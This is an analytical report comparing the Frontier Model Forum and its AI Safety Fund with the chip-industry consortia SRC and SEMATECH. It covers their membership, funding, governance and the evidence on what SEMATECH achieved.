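# The Frontier Model Forum and its AI Safety Fund, judged against SRC and SEMATECH

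## The Forum, the Fund and the two semiconductor consortia

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a US non-profit through which six large AI developers work together on the safety of their most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023. Three months later, they and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund (the Fund), with somewhat more than $10 million for safety research outside the companies. Both bodies borrow from the research consortium, an older arrangement in which rival firms jointly pay for work that each needs but none wants to fund alone.

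The Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), an American chip-industry consortium, has funded university research since 1982. A second American consortium, SEMATECH (short for Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology), worked on chip manufacturing from 1987 to 2015. Both are useful comparisons for the two AI bodies because they kept fierce competitors working together for decades and outsiders have studied them at length.

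### The Frontier Model Forum

The four founders announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint statement, *Frontier Model Forum* (OpenAI, 2023), set out four objectives: to advance safety research, to identify best practices, to share knowledge with governments, academics and civil society, and to support uses of AI against problems such as climate change and cancer. For the first year, the founders singled out a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks, which are tests of what a model can do.

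The Frontier Model Forum has since narrowed its remit, dropping the objective about climate and cancer. Its three stated mandates are now to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help companies, governments, universities and civil society share information on the subject. Most of its work concerns severe risks to public safety, above all the risk that a model might help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or with advanced cyberattacks. It largely leaves out bias, privacy and lost jobs, which many people would also count as AI safety issues.

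In US tax law the Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the category for trade associations and chambers of commerce (charities come under 501(c)(3)). Members' fees fund it, and a board of member representatives oversees its executive director. The Forum says it does not lobby, but this is its own policy rather than a legal requirement, since a 501(c)(6) body may lobby far more freely than a charity. At the launch, however, Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be...*, described it in Fortune as a trade organisation and perhaps the first true AI lobby. The Forum does address government openly, and its *Publications* page lists five responses to US government consultations since September 2024 and testimony at a House subcommittee hearing in June 2026.

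Membership depends on the definition of a "frontier model", which the Forum has changed. In 2023 it meant a large-scale model that exceeded the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read strictly, that covered only future models, since no existing model can exceed the most advanced one. The current definition is a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, on either ordinary performance benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. In October 2026, a developer therefore has to beat the best of the models that were already in wide use in October 2025, but need not match the current leader. The threshold rises as the field advances, and the Forum says it deliberately set it below the state of the art to admit more organisations with something to contribute.

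Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, bringing its membership to six, which is still the total. According to the Forum, each company had to show that it was building toward or deploying frontier models and had a record of putting safeguards into its development process.

None of the three mandates covers making binding rules for members or penalising those that break them. Industry bodies called self-regulatory organisations do this, usually under a public regulator. FINRA, which polices US brokerage firms, is the usual American example. Three of the Forum's founders now want something similar for AI. The Straits Times, in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), reported OpenAI's statement of 15 September that the work had begun. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*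 described a plan to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. She adds that her outlet has not verified the original report and that the companies have not set out any enforcement powers. If the plan goes ahead, rule-making will probably sit outside the Forum, leaving it with the research and information sharing that consortia have traditionally handled.

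### The AI Safety Fund

On 25 October 2023 the four founders announced the Fund and named Chris Meserole, previously at the Brookings Institution, as the Forum's first executive director. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* lists the funders as the four companies, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn. The Fund was meant to support independent researchers at universities, research institutes and start-ups, chiefly in capability evaluations and red teaming. Capability evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as give expert help with virus work, and red teaming is the structured probing of a system for harmful capabilities and outputs. The companies also said the Fund was a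 way to keep the pledge they had made at the White House that year to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their models. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, administered the Fund until it announced its closure in June 2025. The Forum has run the Fund directly since then, according to its *AI Safety Fund* page. The Fund has made two rounds of grants, and the Forum intends to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

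### SRC and SEMATECH

Japanese competition prompted both chip consortia. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, Japanese firms made large gains in integrated circuits while American firms found their own research laboratories increasingly expensive to maintain. According to the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's *Semiconductor Research Corporation*, Intel co-founder Robert Noyce and other industry leaders created SRC in 1982 to address both problems. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip makers' trade body, sponsored it, and Erich Bloch, a vice-president of IBM, chaired it.

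SRC collects money from companies and contracts with university teams to do research. From the beginning, it has aimed to produce long-range research that all the sponsors could use and to train graduates whom they could hire. The supply of graduates gave companies a reason to pay even when a given project came to nothing.

SRC is still active and is based in North Carolina. More than 25 companies and government agencies take part, and more than 100 universities are under contract. Government later became a partner. The Semiconductor Industry Association describes the Focus Center Research Program, which SRC began in 1998, as a partnership of industry, government and universities. The program has had several successors, and the latest, JUMP 2.0, has seven research centres on subjects such as AI hardware, memory and communications. SRC also publishes roadmaps in which the industry sets out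 the research problems it needs solved and in what order. The most recent, published in 2023, covers microelectronics and advanced packaging.

SEMATECH came five years after SRC and was more ambitious and more disputed. The United States had lost its lead in the world chip market to Japan in 1986. Japanese firms had benefited from a joint national project on very dense chips, but American antitrust law discouraged rivals from doing research and development together. Congress had the Japanese project's success in view when it eased that obstacle with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH* credits with making the American consortium possible. Fourteen US chip makers, including Intel and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH in 1987. The Defense Department matched their money, to a total of about $500 million over five years.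 Some Americans objected on principle, and the consortium became a test case in the argument over "industrial policy", or government support for chosen industries, according to *Implementing the CHIPS Act* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

SRC had left laboratory work to universities, but SEMATECH opened its own research plant in Austin, Texas, in 1988, where it could study manufacturing on real equipment. According to MIT Technology Review (2011), it aimed to find ways "to reduce manufacturing costs and product defects". This led it to work closely with the firms that supply chip makers with machinery. In 1989 SEMATECH put a substantial part of its resources into GCA, a struggling Massachusetts maker of steppers, the machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. The money modernised GCA's factory, but too few chip makers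 wanted the steppers, and the factory closed in 1993. A consortium can improve a supplier's product and its members may still not buy it, just as they may not adopt a safety practice that it publishes.

American chip makers regained the lead in the 1990s, helped also by a trade agreement and a recession in Japan. SEMATECH's board then decided to stop taking federal matching money after 1996, and the consortium became international, with members that at one point made up about half of the world chip market. It formed a partnership with the State University of New York at Albany in 2003 and moved its headquarters there. The Computer History Museum's *1978*, a timeline entry on research consortia, dates the move to 2003, though other accounts give 2007. In 2004 SEMATECH turned its research plant into a separate for-profit subsidiary. The consortium went through a long decline, and SUNY Polytechnic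 absorbed what was left of it in 2015.

### Why rivals share research, and why some do not pay

CSIS (2022) places the research SRC supports between "blue sky" basic science and early product development. Such work is usually called precompetitive research, which rival firms share because none expects to win customers by keeping it private.

Suppose, for example, that four chip makers find that very thin wires inside their chips fail early. Discovering the cause would cost $10 million and save each firm $4 million, so no firm would do the work alone. If the four split the bill, each would pay $2.5 million and come out $1.5 million ahead. None would give up an advantage over the others, because buyers expect wires to last and choose among the four for other reasons.

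The arrangement is vulnerable to free riding, in which a firm benefits from shared work without paying for it. In the same example, if the results become public, a firm that refuses to contribute still saves $4 million, more than the $1.5 million it would have gained as a member. When one firm drops out, the other three pay about $3.3 million each and still gain a little. When a second follows, the remaining two would have to pay $5 million each for something worth $4 million, so the project ends, although it would have left all four firms better off. A consortium can reserve the results for members for a time, offer members something outsiders cannot get, such as early contact with graduates, or find a government to pay part of the cost.

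The National Academies describe American chip firms as fierce competitors whose joint research through SRC and SEMATECH nevertheless pooled expertise, lowered costs and spread knowledge through the industry.

### How far the comparison carries

SRC is the closer match for the Fund. Both collect company money and pass it to outside researchers, so their grants can be compared on size, selection method and usefulness to the sponsors. They differ most in permanence. SRC has raised money and commissioned research for more than four decades, while the Fund started with a single commitment and is now spending what is left. The Fund also took philanthropic money from the start, so it is only partly an industry venture.

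The Forum resembles SEMATECH more than SRC. Both the Forum and SEMATECH are membership bodies in which competitors try to agree on better methods for work they all do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* lists four workstreams: biology, cyber risk, the security of AI systems, and frontier AI frameworks (a developer's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards follow). These workstreams produce expert meetings, short briefs and longer technical reports. SEMATECH could run a machine in its own plant and count the defects, but the Forum has no laboratory and depends on what its members know and are willing to tell.

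The lack of a shared laboratory may matter less than it seems. Semiconductor firms had reason to buy a chip plant together. AI safety research largely requires models and the computers that run them, and the Forum's members already own both, so a shared laboratory would duplicate much of what they have. But without one the Forum is less independent, because it has no facility of its own for checking whether a recommended test or safeguard works.

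A more fundamental difference is who benefits. SRC and SEMATECH offered their members better products and lower costs, whereas safety research mostly protects people outside the member companies. Suppose the $10 million in the earlier example buys a test for whether a model gives dangerous help with virus work. The test spares the public $100 million in expected harm, but only $1 million of that would fall on each of four developers. Acting purely in their own interest, the four together would pay at most $4 million. Dividing the bill differently would not close the $6 million gap, because most of the beneficiaries are not members. The rest has to come from governments, philanthropists, or companies willing to spend more than their own interest would justify.

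This difference can be overstated. The Defense Department paid into SEMATECH because policymakers thought it served a national interest beyond its members' profits. AI developers also have a commercial stake in safety. When Amazon joined the Forum, its general counsel spoke of experiences that customers trust, and a disaster with one company's model could expose all of them to lawsuits, lost customers and hasty regulation. That stake is surely smaller than the harm the public would suffer, but how much smaller is hard to estimate.

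A chip maker that ignored a cheaper process lost profit, so a chip consortium could rely largely on market pressure to get its results used. An AI developer that ignores a recommended safeguard may save money or release a model sooner, while much of the risk falls on other people. In the Forum's case, adoption (a member's actual use of a shared result in its own work) therefore needs separate proof, since the publication of a good report does not show that members use it.

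Another difference is free riding, which was a loss for a chip consortium. When a non-member uses a safety body's published test without paying, the body has succeeded, even if its members may resent the bill. The Forum and the Fund thus have good reason to give away what SRC or SEMATECH might have held back, and less to offer in return for a contribution.

Safety results are also harder to count than manufacturing results. A factory routinely records its costs per chip and defects per wafer, but there is no record of an attack that never happened. The Forum is also only three years old, while SRC is 44 and SEMATECH lasted 28 years, so it is fairer to compare the Forum with SEMATECH in 1990 than with SEMATECH's whole record.

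Even with these allowances, anyone judging the Forum and the Fund can ask the questions that a sponsor of SRC or SEMATECH would have asked. How much money is there, and is it enough for the task? Does it pay for research, staff or meetings? Who makes the decisions, and can anyone outside the member companies overrule them? Which developers belong, and which stay away? What do the two bodies produce that the companies would not have produced separately? Who uses it, inside and outside the member companies?

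## What SRC and SEMATECH achieved, and how it was measured

American chip makers regained the lead from Japan within a decade of founding SEMATECH, but this does not show that SEMATECH caused the recovery. A consortium deserves credit only for what would not have happened without it, which evaluators call its additionality. Evaluators could not observe how the chip industry of the 1990s would have developed without SEMATECH, so they estimated it by comparing members with other firms, asking members what they had gained, or tracking share prices after SEMATECH announced a result.

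Few economists tried to measure what SEMATECH achieved. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, a chapter in a National Research Council volume, Flamm and Wang (2003) counted three studies with any claim to rigour, although they thought SEMATECH was perhaps the most significant American research consortium since the antitrust reform of 1984. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reviewed SEMATECH repeatedly during the consortium's first five years. Its reviews contain the most detail about how members used SEMATECH's results, but they rely heavily on what the members reported.

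### A program that changed direction

SEMATECH's stated mission was to help American firms regain world leadership in chip manufacturing by the end of 1992. It first planned to spend more than 80 percent of its budget internally, mostly on its plant in Austin. GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) recounts that an internal study in 1989 found members expected to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their most advanced factories from American suppliers. Sales that low threatened the suppliers' survival. SEMATECH moved money from manufacturing methods to projects with equipment makers, and dropped its work on testing, assembling and packaging chips. By 1991 it was spending about 48 percent of its budget on outside research and using only about 60 percent of its plant's capacity.

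Grindley, Mowery and Silverman say in *SEMATECH and collaborative research* (1994) that SEMATECH's original aim of developing next-generation manufacturing technology had proved hard to achieve. GAO partly blamed planning, arguing that if SEMATECH had studied the suppliers at the start, it could have moved money to them sooner and perhaps built a cheaper plant. SEMATECH's officials replied that a consortium needs flexibility to respond to changing conditions. Both points seem fair, since the switch to funding suppliers addressed a real problem that a better survey in 1987 would probably have revealed.

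The switch also changed who could benefit. SEMATECH at first licensed its knowledge only to members for two years, but an improved machine helps any chip maker that buys it. To protect members, SEMATECH initially barred suppliers from selling jointly developed equipment to anyone else for a year. Suppliers objected that they had to sell worldwide to survive, and in 1991 SEMATECH replaced the ban with a right for members to order and receive the equipment first.

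This makes SEMATECH hard to evaluate by comparing members with non-members. If a better machine helps both groups equally, the comparison shows no effect, even though the whole industry is better off. It is unclear how much non-members gained. Executives of ten non-member chip makers told GAO that their companies had generally benefited slightly at most, but half thought SEMATECH was improving the industry's competitive position at least moderately.

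### Less duplication or less effort?

The best-known evaluation, Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), examined how much SEMATECH's members spent on research. It used the published accounts of 71 American semiconductor firms from 1970 to 1993. The sample covered firms whose main business was semiconductors, so it included only six of SEMATECH's 14 original members and left out diversified companies such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard.

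Before 1988 the six members spent an average of 10.5 percent of sales on research and development, and afterwards 11.4 percent. The average at other firms rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 percent. Some of that rise may have come from young, research-heavy firms replacing older ones, so Irwin and Klenow adjusted for each firm's usual level of spending, its spending the year before, its age, and industry-wide changes each year. After these adjustments, membership was associated with a drop in research spending of 1.0 to 1.8 percent of sales. Using 1.4 percent as a rough midpoint, they calculated that SEMATECH had reduced members' spending by about $300 million a year, or 9 percent of the industry's total.

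Irwin and Klenow had set out two hypotheses about how SEMATECH might affect its members' total research spending. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, spending rises because members bind themselves to pay for research that each would otherwise leave to its rivals. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, it falls because members stop paying separately for the same work. They thought the fall in spending clearly fitted the sharing hypothesis better.

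A simplified version of their model shows how the saving arises. Suppose 14 equal-sized firms each pay 1 percent of their sales into a pool and the government doubles it. The pool then equals 28 percent of one firm's sales, and every member receives all the results. If each dollar the pool spends is worth ten cents of a firm's own research, each member gets research worth 2.8 percent of its sales for a payment of 1 percent. It can cut its total research spending by 1.8 percent of sales and know as much as before. The estimated cut of 1.4 percent of sales requires a pooled dollar to be worth only about nine cents to each member, so fairly modest results from SEMATECH could explain it.

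However, the accounts would show the same fall if members had done less research. A firm might pay its dues, cut its own laboratory's budget by more than that amount, and get little from the consortium in return. Members acquired the same knowledge for $300 million less if they were eliminating duplication, but if they were reducing their effort, the industry learned less while the government paid half of SEMATECH's bill.

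To tell these cases apart, an evaluator needs to know what the research produced. Irwin and Klenow looked for an effect on labour productivity, but the figures varied too much from year to year for them to detect one. They did find that members' profits rose by 5 to 7 percent of sales compared with those of other firms, which they considered broadly consistent with sharing. This is weak support, because a firm that cuts useful research also saves money at first. The gain in profit was several times larger than the estimated saving on research, so something else probably contributed to it. When Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 past and present members, five answered. Three said that SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said that it had let them spend less by making their research more efficient.

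Flamm and Wang later obtained some of the original data and found serious errors in the published results. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results, one measuring research against sales and the other against assets. They had also printed one estimate as a fall of 1.04 percentage points when the correct figure was about 0.01, which is almost no effect. The comparison group was also questionable. All six members made a broad range of chips, but only five of the 65 other firms did. Ten of the 71 firms designed chips without manufacturing them, and another 12 were not directly involved in making semiconductors.

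Flamm and Wang sorted the firms by type, added 46 more and extended the period to 1998. Among the broad chip makers, membership was associated with a fall in research spending of about 2.3 percent of sales when they gave larger firms more weight, and with a rise of about 1.2 percent when they weighted all firms equally. The margins of error were wide, but most of their estimates were negative, and they concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH had probably reduced members' spending somewhat. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect better than its size, and the $300 million figure is best treated as a rough illustration.

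They also disputed what one could conclude from a fall in spending. Irwin and Klenow had assumed that SEMATECH's research replaced similar work inside the companies. If it made the companies' own projects more worthwhile, sharing could raise spending. Suppose two firms each need $30 million of groundwork before they can begin a $10 million project of their own that would earn $35 million. Alone, each would spend $40 million to earn $35 million, so neither starts. If they split the groundwork, each spends $25 million and gains $10 million, and their combined research spending rises from zero to $50 million. One therefore cannot tell from total spending whether a consortium works by sharing results or by committing its members to pay.

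The dispute bears on whether such cooperation needs public money. Irwin and Klenow argued that if firms gain by avoiding duplicate research, they have their own reasons to cooperate and need no subsidy. Flamm and Wang answered that an invention can be worth more to society than its inventor can earn from customers, even when no rival copies it, so a subsidy may still be justified. Neither argument establishes whether the SEMATECH subsidy was worth its cost.

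The end of federal funding in 1996 provided a more direct test. Members kept paying for SEMATECH, and according to Flamm and Wang they paid more than when the government was matching their money. In their view, the only certain conclusion about SEMATECH is that a substantial share of its members found it worth the price. These payments are better evidence than survey answers because the companies were spending their own money and were free to leave. But they do not show that the subsidy was unnecessary from the start. The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, told GAO that federal money had been critical in 1987, when many experts thought chip makers could not cooperate. DARPA had overseen the grants, so it was hardly neutral, but its account is plausible because firms may need help to try an arrangement that they will later pay for themselves.

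### What members said they gained

*Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (Link, Teece and Finan, 1996) estimated the members' internal rate of return, the annual return at which a project's benefits just cover its costs, for a sample of projects that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993. Members had never consistently recorded what SEMATECH was worth to them. Some companies offered estimates, and the researchers entered zero for benefits that the others would not put a figure on, so they thought their results probably understated the true returns. Flamm and Wang were somewhat suspicious of the figures that companies did supply, because they were estimated after the event.

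Such records were rare in other consortia too. Link and Finan noted in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research* that there were few detailed case studies of what companies got back from joint research, although such ventures had multiplied since 1984. Even a good estimate of the return to members would leave out gains to chip buyers and non-members. It would also not show whether the research depended on the consortium, because a member might have carried out a profitable project alone.

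GAO asked the members in 1992 to judge their returns from SEMATECH, and 13 of the 14 original members replied. According to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992), six said they were breaking even or better. AT&T and Texas Instruments said they had broken even or gained for the first time in 1991. Harris and LSI Logic, which had preferred the original work on manufacturing methods, had not received the returns they expected. Three others, including Intel, gave examples of benefits but no overall answer. Yet a trade magazine reported that year that Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million for an annual payment of about $17 million. The difference between Intel's claim and its reply to GAO suggests that such estimates were uncertain even inside a company that was pleased with SEMATECH.

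SEMATECH later made much larger claims. When the consortium had been running for nearly 20 years, one of its strategists told a conference that it gave members an annual return of 540 percent and had produced $2 billion in value over five years, according to the trade publication Silicon Semiconductor. SEMATECH depended on its members' fees, so these figures deserve much less weight than the members' decision to keep paying.

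A 1996 doctoral study by John Horrigan, described by Flamm and Wang, examined how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. Prices rose markedly for members that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but hardly moved for specialist chip makers such as Intel. Horrigan also found some evidence of gains among non-members. These results suggest that investors expected much of the benefit to reach the users of chips, though share prices reflect only what investors believe at the time.

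The members' most convincing reports concern particular tools and practices. SEMATECH developed a standard way to calculate the full cost of owning a machine, including its price, running costs and the proportion of good chips it produced. At least eight of the 13 companies that replied to GAO had adopted it, and more than 100 suppliers had asked for the software. SEMATECH also helped a supplier called Silicon Valley Group, which was trying to develop 28 subsystems at once because several chip makers had asked for different modifications. A SEMATECH team ranked the requests by priority, the first ten subsystems became the standard product, and development took nine months less. A single chip maker would have struggled to do this because it could not speak for the supplier's other customers. The case for additionality here is fairly strong, even without a statistical comparison.

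SEMATECH also persuaded chip makers to share plans and performance data with equipment makers they had not previously worked with closely. GAO interviewed executives at 26 of these suppliers, and 23 said that relations with SEMATECH's members had improved since the consortium issued guidelines on the subject in 1990.

### Did SEMATECH rescue the industry?

Profits among American chip firms began to recover in 1988. Irwin and Klenow thought that three other changes in the same years might explain most of the recovery. The dollar had fallen sharply, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A trade agreement with Japan had weakened foreign competition. Demand was also shifting from memory chips, where Japanese firms were strong, to microprocessors, where Intel and other American firms led. The shift continued, and by 2004 microprocessors made up more than 46 percent of American chip shipments,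 according to the National Research Council's *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009).

The timing supports them. By February 1991 SEMATECH had completed only nine projects and expected to finish most of the rest late that year or in 1992, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Efforts to Develop and Transfer Manufacturing Technology* (1991). Projects still under way then cannot have started a recovery three years earlier, though they may have helped sustain it.

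Factory performance supports the case for SEMATECH better than sales do, because exchange rates and trade rules affect it much less directly. VLSI Research, a firm that tracked the industry, estimated that the share of American chips passing their final test on the wafer rose from 60 percent in 1986 to 84 percent in 1991. The Japanese figure rose from 75 to 93 percent, so the gap narrowed from 15 percentage points to 9. VLSI Research credited SEMATECH for this, but the firm's own figures show that the American rate had already reached 74 percent by 1989, before SEMATECH had finished much of its work. Conversations between engineers may have helped before any project was complete, or the companies may have been improving anyway under pressure from Japan.

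Members also changed what they planned to buy. Motorola told GAO that almost 80 percent of the equipment in a new factory would be American, although it had originally expected to buy most of it abroad. Intel planned to buy an extra $150 million of equipment and materials from American rather than foreign suppliers. Both companies attributed the change to SEMATECH, so it is better evidence of additionality than the industry's overall market share. However, the same review also counted GCA's new steppers among SEMATECH's successes and reported that they had caught up with Japanese technology, and GCA's factory closed only a year later. The seven member executives GAO interviewed in 1991 had rightly doubted whether GCA would sell enough machines.

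GAO concluded in July 1992 that American firms had stopped losing market share but that SEMATECH's part in this was unclear. It also found SEMATECH on schedule to show by the end of the year that it could make state-of-the-art chips with only American equipment. SEMATECH and several members expected this to help the industry match Japan in equipment, whereas the original mission was to surpass it. SEMATECH probably contributed to the later recovery through better equipment and closer relations with suppliers, but the evidence falls well short of showing that it saved the American chip industry.

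### How results reached the companies

Member companies lent SEMATECH their own engineers and managers, usually for about two years. In March 1991 these assignees held 212 of the 336 management and technical posts in SEMATECH's operating divisions. They worked alongside engineers from rival firms and took home practical knowledge that a written report might not convey. Five of the seven executives whom GAO interviewed that year considered this personal contact the most effective way to transfer technology; one preferred workshops and another written reports. All seven said SEMATECH's results had improved their companies' operations. Four companies had adopted its methods for evaluating and improving equipment, and two had used its factory designs. The executives sat on SEMATECH's technical advisory board and had reason to speak well of it, but they could name what their companies had used.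 Of 19 returned assignees whom GAO interviewed later, 14 called the experience valuable or very valuable. But the method was expensive, and executives at smaller chip firms said they could not spare their best engineers for a year or more.

SRC attaches mentors from its member companies to the university projects it supports. The mentors keep their company jobs, so a firm can follow several projects without losing an engineer. A mentor can warn a university team that a promising method would not work in a factory, hear about results early, and get to know students the company may want to hire. Mentoring is less demanding for a company than secondment, but a mentor brings back early results that the company still has to develop, whereas an assignee has often used a new method on real equipment before going home. GAO's interviews give some idea of how well secondment worked, but they did not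 cover SRC's mentors.

### Students and patents at SRC

None of the evaluations described above measured SRC's effect on its members. SRC mainly produces trained students and early research, which are easy to count but difficult to credit to SRC. Suppose SRC supports 100 doctoral students and its members hire 60 of them. If 70 of the 100 would have found other funding for the same work without SRC, and members would have hired 42 of those, SRC has added 18 hires rather than 60. To estimate the number added, an evaluator could compare the students SRC supported with similar students whose projects it narrowly turned down.

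Patents raise a similar problem. A patent from a university project shows that the team invented something, but not that a member company used it or that the team would have failed to invent it with a government grant instead. SRC's own totals for students and patents therefore describe the scale of its work, but cannot show how much would have happened without it. SRC may still have achieved at least as much as SEMATECH, and the fact that its members keep paying suggests that they value what they get.

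### What a consortium can be shown to have done

The achievements below run from the best supported to the least.

1. **Kept rivals paying for joint work.** SEMATECH's members paid more after the federal subsidy ended than they had before, and SRC has lasted since 1982. This is evidence from conduct, though it shows value to the companies rather than to the public.
2. **Spread common tools and practices.** At least eight of the 13 SEMATECH members that answered GAO had adopted its method for calculating equipment costs. The reports come from the companies themselves, but they are specific.
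3. **Improved relations with suppliers and changed purchasing plans.** Most of the suppliers that GAO interviewed saw better relations, and some members planned to buy more American equipment, though plans are weaker evidence than sales.
4. **Reduced duplicate research.** Most estimates suggest that SEMATECH's members spent somewhat less on research, but the figures are unstable and cannot rule out a simple fall in effort.
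5. **Enlarged the supply of trained researchers.** None of the evaluations tested how many of the graduates trained on SRC projects would have entered the industry anyway.
6. **Restored an industry's competitive position.** SEMATECH may have helped, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the exchange rate, the trade agreement and the shift to microprocessors.

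## How much money each body had

SEMATECH had a budget of about $200 million a year, roughly half of it federal money. The Forum took in $3 million in its 2025 fiscal year. The ratio of 67 to one understates the difference because SEMATECH's budget is in 1990 dollars. In other ways it overstates the difference, because SEMATECH received a government subsidy that the Forum does not and ran a chip plant, while the Forum mostly holds meetings and writes reports.

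### The Forum's income and spending

The Frontier Model Forum's annual report gives operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal 2024 and $3 million for fiscal 2025. The Forum's tax filing for July 2023 to June 2024, available on Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes the filings of US non-profits, shows that members paid exactly $2 million in dues that year. The Forum paid no grants and spent $1.03 million, including $402,000 on staff, $202,000 on lawyers, $165,000 on advertising and $74,000 on travel.

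The Forum ended the year with $975,000 in hand, nearly half its income. Its executive director started in October 2023 and its next employee only in March 2024, so a lack of staff probably limited its work that year more than a lack of money did.

This period is labeled fiscal 2023 in the filing, after the year in which it began. It is almost certainly the same twelve months as fiscal 2024 in the annual report, since the revenue matches. Neither document gives the fee for each member, but the totals suggest a flat $500,000. At that rate, the four founders would have paid $2 million in the first year, and six members $3 million in the next. The filing shows exactly $500,000 still owed to the Forum in June 2024, which could be one member's fee. If the fee is flat, Anthropic pays as much as Amazon, a far larger company.

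The Forum appears to have spent 55 percent of its money on programs in fiscal 2024 and 61 percent in fiscal 2025, while the share spent on administration fell from 42 to 35 percent. The remaining 3 or 4 percent went to development, which in the tax filing covers the criteria and application process for new members. A large administrative share is unsurprising in a new organisation, because a small staff needs much the same legal and accounting work as a larger one. If the Forum spent all of its $3 million in fiscal 2025, about $1.8 million went to programs.

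### The size of the Fund

The Frontier Model Forum describes the Fund on its website as a "$10 million+" initiative, and its annual report gives the more specific figure of $12 million. The Fund's two rounds of grants came to about $9.2 million, which would leave at most $2.8 million of the $12 million before running costs. According to the annual report, more than $10 million has been allocated, which would leave less than $2 million.

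The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* names the four founders and their philanthropic partners, but neither it nor the annual report gives the amount each contributed, so the companies' share is unclear. If the four companies provided the whole $12 million in equal parts, each gave $3 million, or $1.5 million if philanthropies provided half. Over the three years since the launch, each founder would have given $500,000 to $1 million a year, which is one to two times the Forum's apparent membership fee.

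The Forum's first tax filing shows no contributions received and no grants paid, so the Fund's money was outside the Forum's accounts while the Meridian Institute administered the Fund. The Forum took over in June 2025, so its later accounts may include the remaining money, which should not be counted twice. A large increase in the Forum's total revenue after that date would not necessarily mean that members were paying higher fees.

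### SEMATECH's dues and the government's half

According to Tech Monitor, the Semiconductor Industry Association first planned to recruit 20 to 30 members for SEMATECH, charge each 1 percent of annual sales and raise $125 million a year, provided the government matched it. SEMATECH ended up with 14 members, which together contributed about $100 million a year, and the government contributed about the same. Congress appropriated $100 million for fiscal 1988 and the same for 1989, and members had to provide at least half of the operating budget, according to GAO's first review. By the end of 1991 the companies had contributed $393 million, DARPA $370 million and Texas about $6 million.

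The public paid somewhat more than these figures show. Some members counted their dues as overhead on government contracts, so the government reimbursed part of those dues. The GAO later found that the accounting rules allowed this, and that members would still have paid their half even if the reimbursements were counted as public money.

Irwin and Klenow give the dues as 1 percent of a company's semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A firm with $500 million in sales therefore owed $5 million. A firm with $50 million in sales owed the minimum, which was 2 percent of its sales, and one with $5 billion owed the maximum, which was only 0.3 percent.

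Flamm and Wang instead describe the ceiling as 15 percent of the private half of the budget. With a private half of $100 million, both versions give a ceiling of $15 million. The percentage version may explain why Intel reportedly paid about $17 million a year, since one press account put SEMATECH's 1991 budget at $233 million, and 15 percent of half that is $17.5 million. SEMATECH did not publish what each member paid.

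In 1992 DARPA proposed to cut its annual contribution to $80 million. Ten of the 12 remaining members told GAO or indicated that they were unwilling to pay more to make up the difference. Texas Instruments said it would have to take the money from areas such as new product development. Yet members paid more after the subsidy ended, so companies' claims about what they can afford while seeking a subsidy are a poor guide to what they will pay without one.

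SEMATECH was still large by the Forum's standards in its later years. According to the trade publication Semiconductor Digest, its international arm and a related project on larger wafers had a combined budget of about $80 million from 15 companies in the late 1990s, or an average of $5.3 million each. In 2012, three years before it ended, SEMATECH had gross receipts of $78.9 million, according to a filing republished by Civic Intelligence.

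### SRC's money

SRC channels part of its money through an affiliate, SRCco, which pays for university research centres that serve both industry and defence. SRCco's revenue was between $44 million and $54 million in each year from 2021 to 2024, according to filings on Civic Intelligence. The 2024 figure, $53.5 million, is more than four times the size of the whole Fund. SRC as a whole must handle at least that much, although the total includes federal money as well as company fees.

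SRC received government money well before the joint program of 1998. The grants database Grantome lists a National Science Foundation award to SRC of $2.49 million, running from August 1991 to January 1995, to continue the government's participation. That is roughly $700,000 a year, far less than the federal government's half of SEMATECH's funding.

SRCco took in $44.5 million and spent $61.9 million in 2023, a deficit of $17.4 million, and returned to surplus the next year. Doctoral projects last several years, so a research funder needs to be able to keep paying for them through a year of low income. The Fund has no comparable source of new money.

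Drawing on interviews and SRC's own documents, Logar, Diaz Anadon and Narayanamurti (2014) concluded in *Semiconductor Research Corporation* that SRC had low overhead. Its size presumably helps, because it can spread the cost of administering contracts and accounts over many projects.

### The comparison in steps

SEMATECH had $200 million in about 1990, when it was roughly as old as the Forum is now. US consumer prices are now about two and a half times as high, so that is worth about $500 million today. The government provided half, and the other $250 million came from 14 members. That is about $18 million each, compared with $500,000 for each member of the Forum.

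| Measure | SEMATECH, about 1990 | Forum, fiscal 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget or revenue, prices of the time | $200 million | $3 million | 67 |
| The same in today's prices | about $500 million | $3 million | 167 |
| Members' money only, today's prices | about $250 million | $3 million | 83 |
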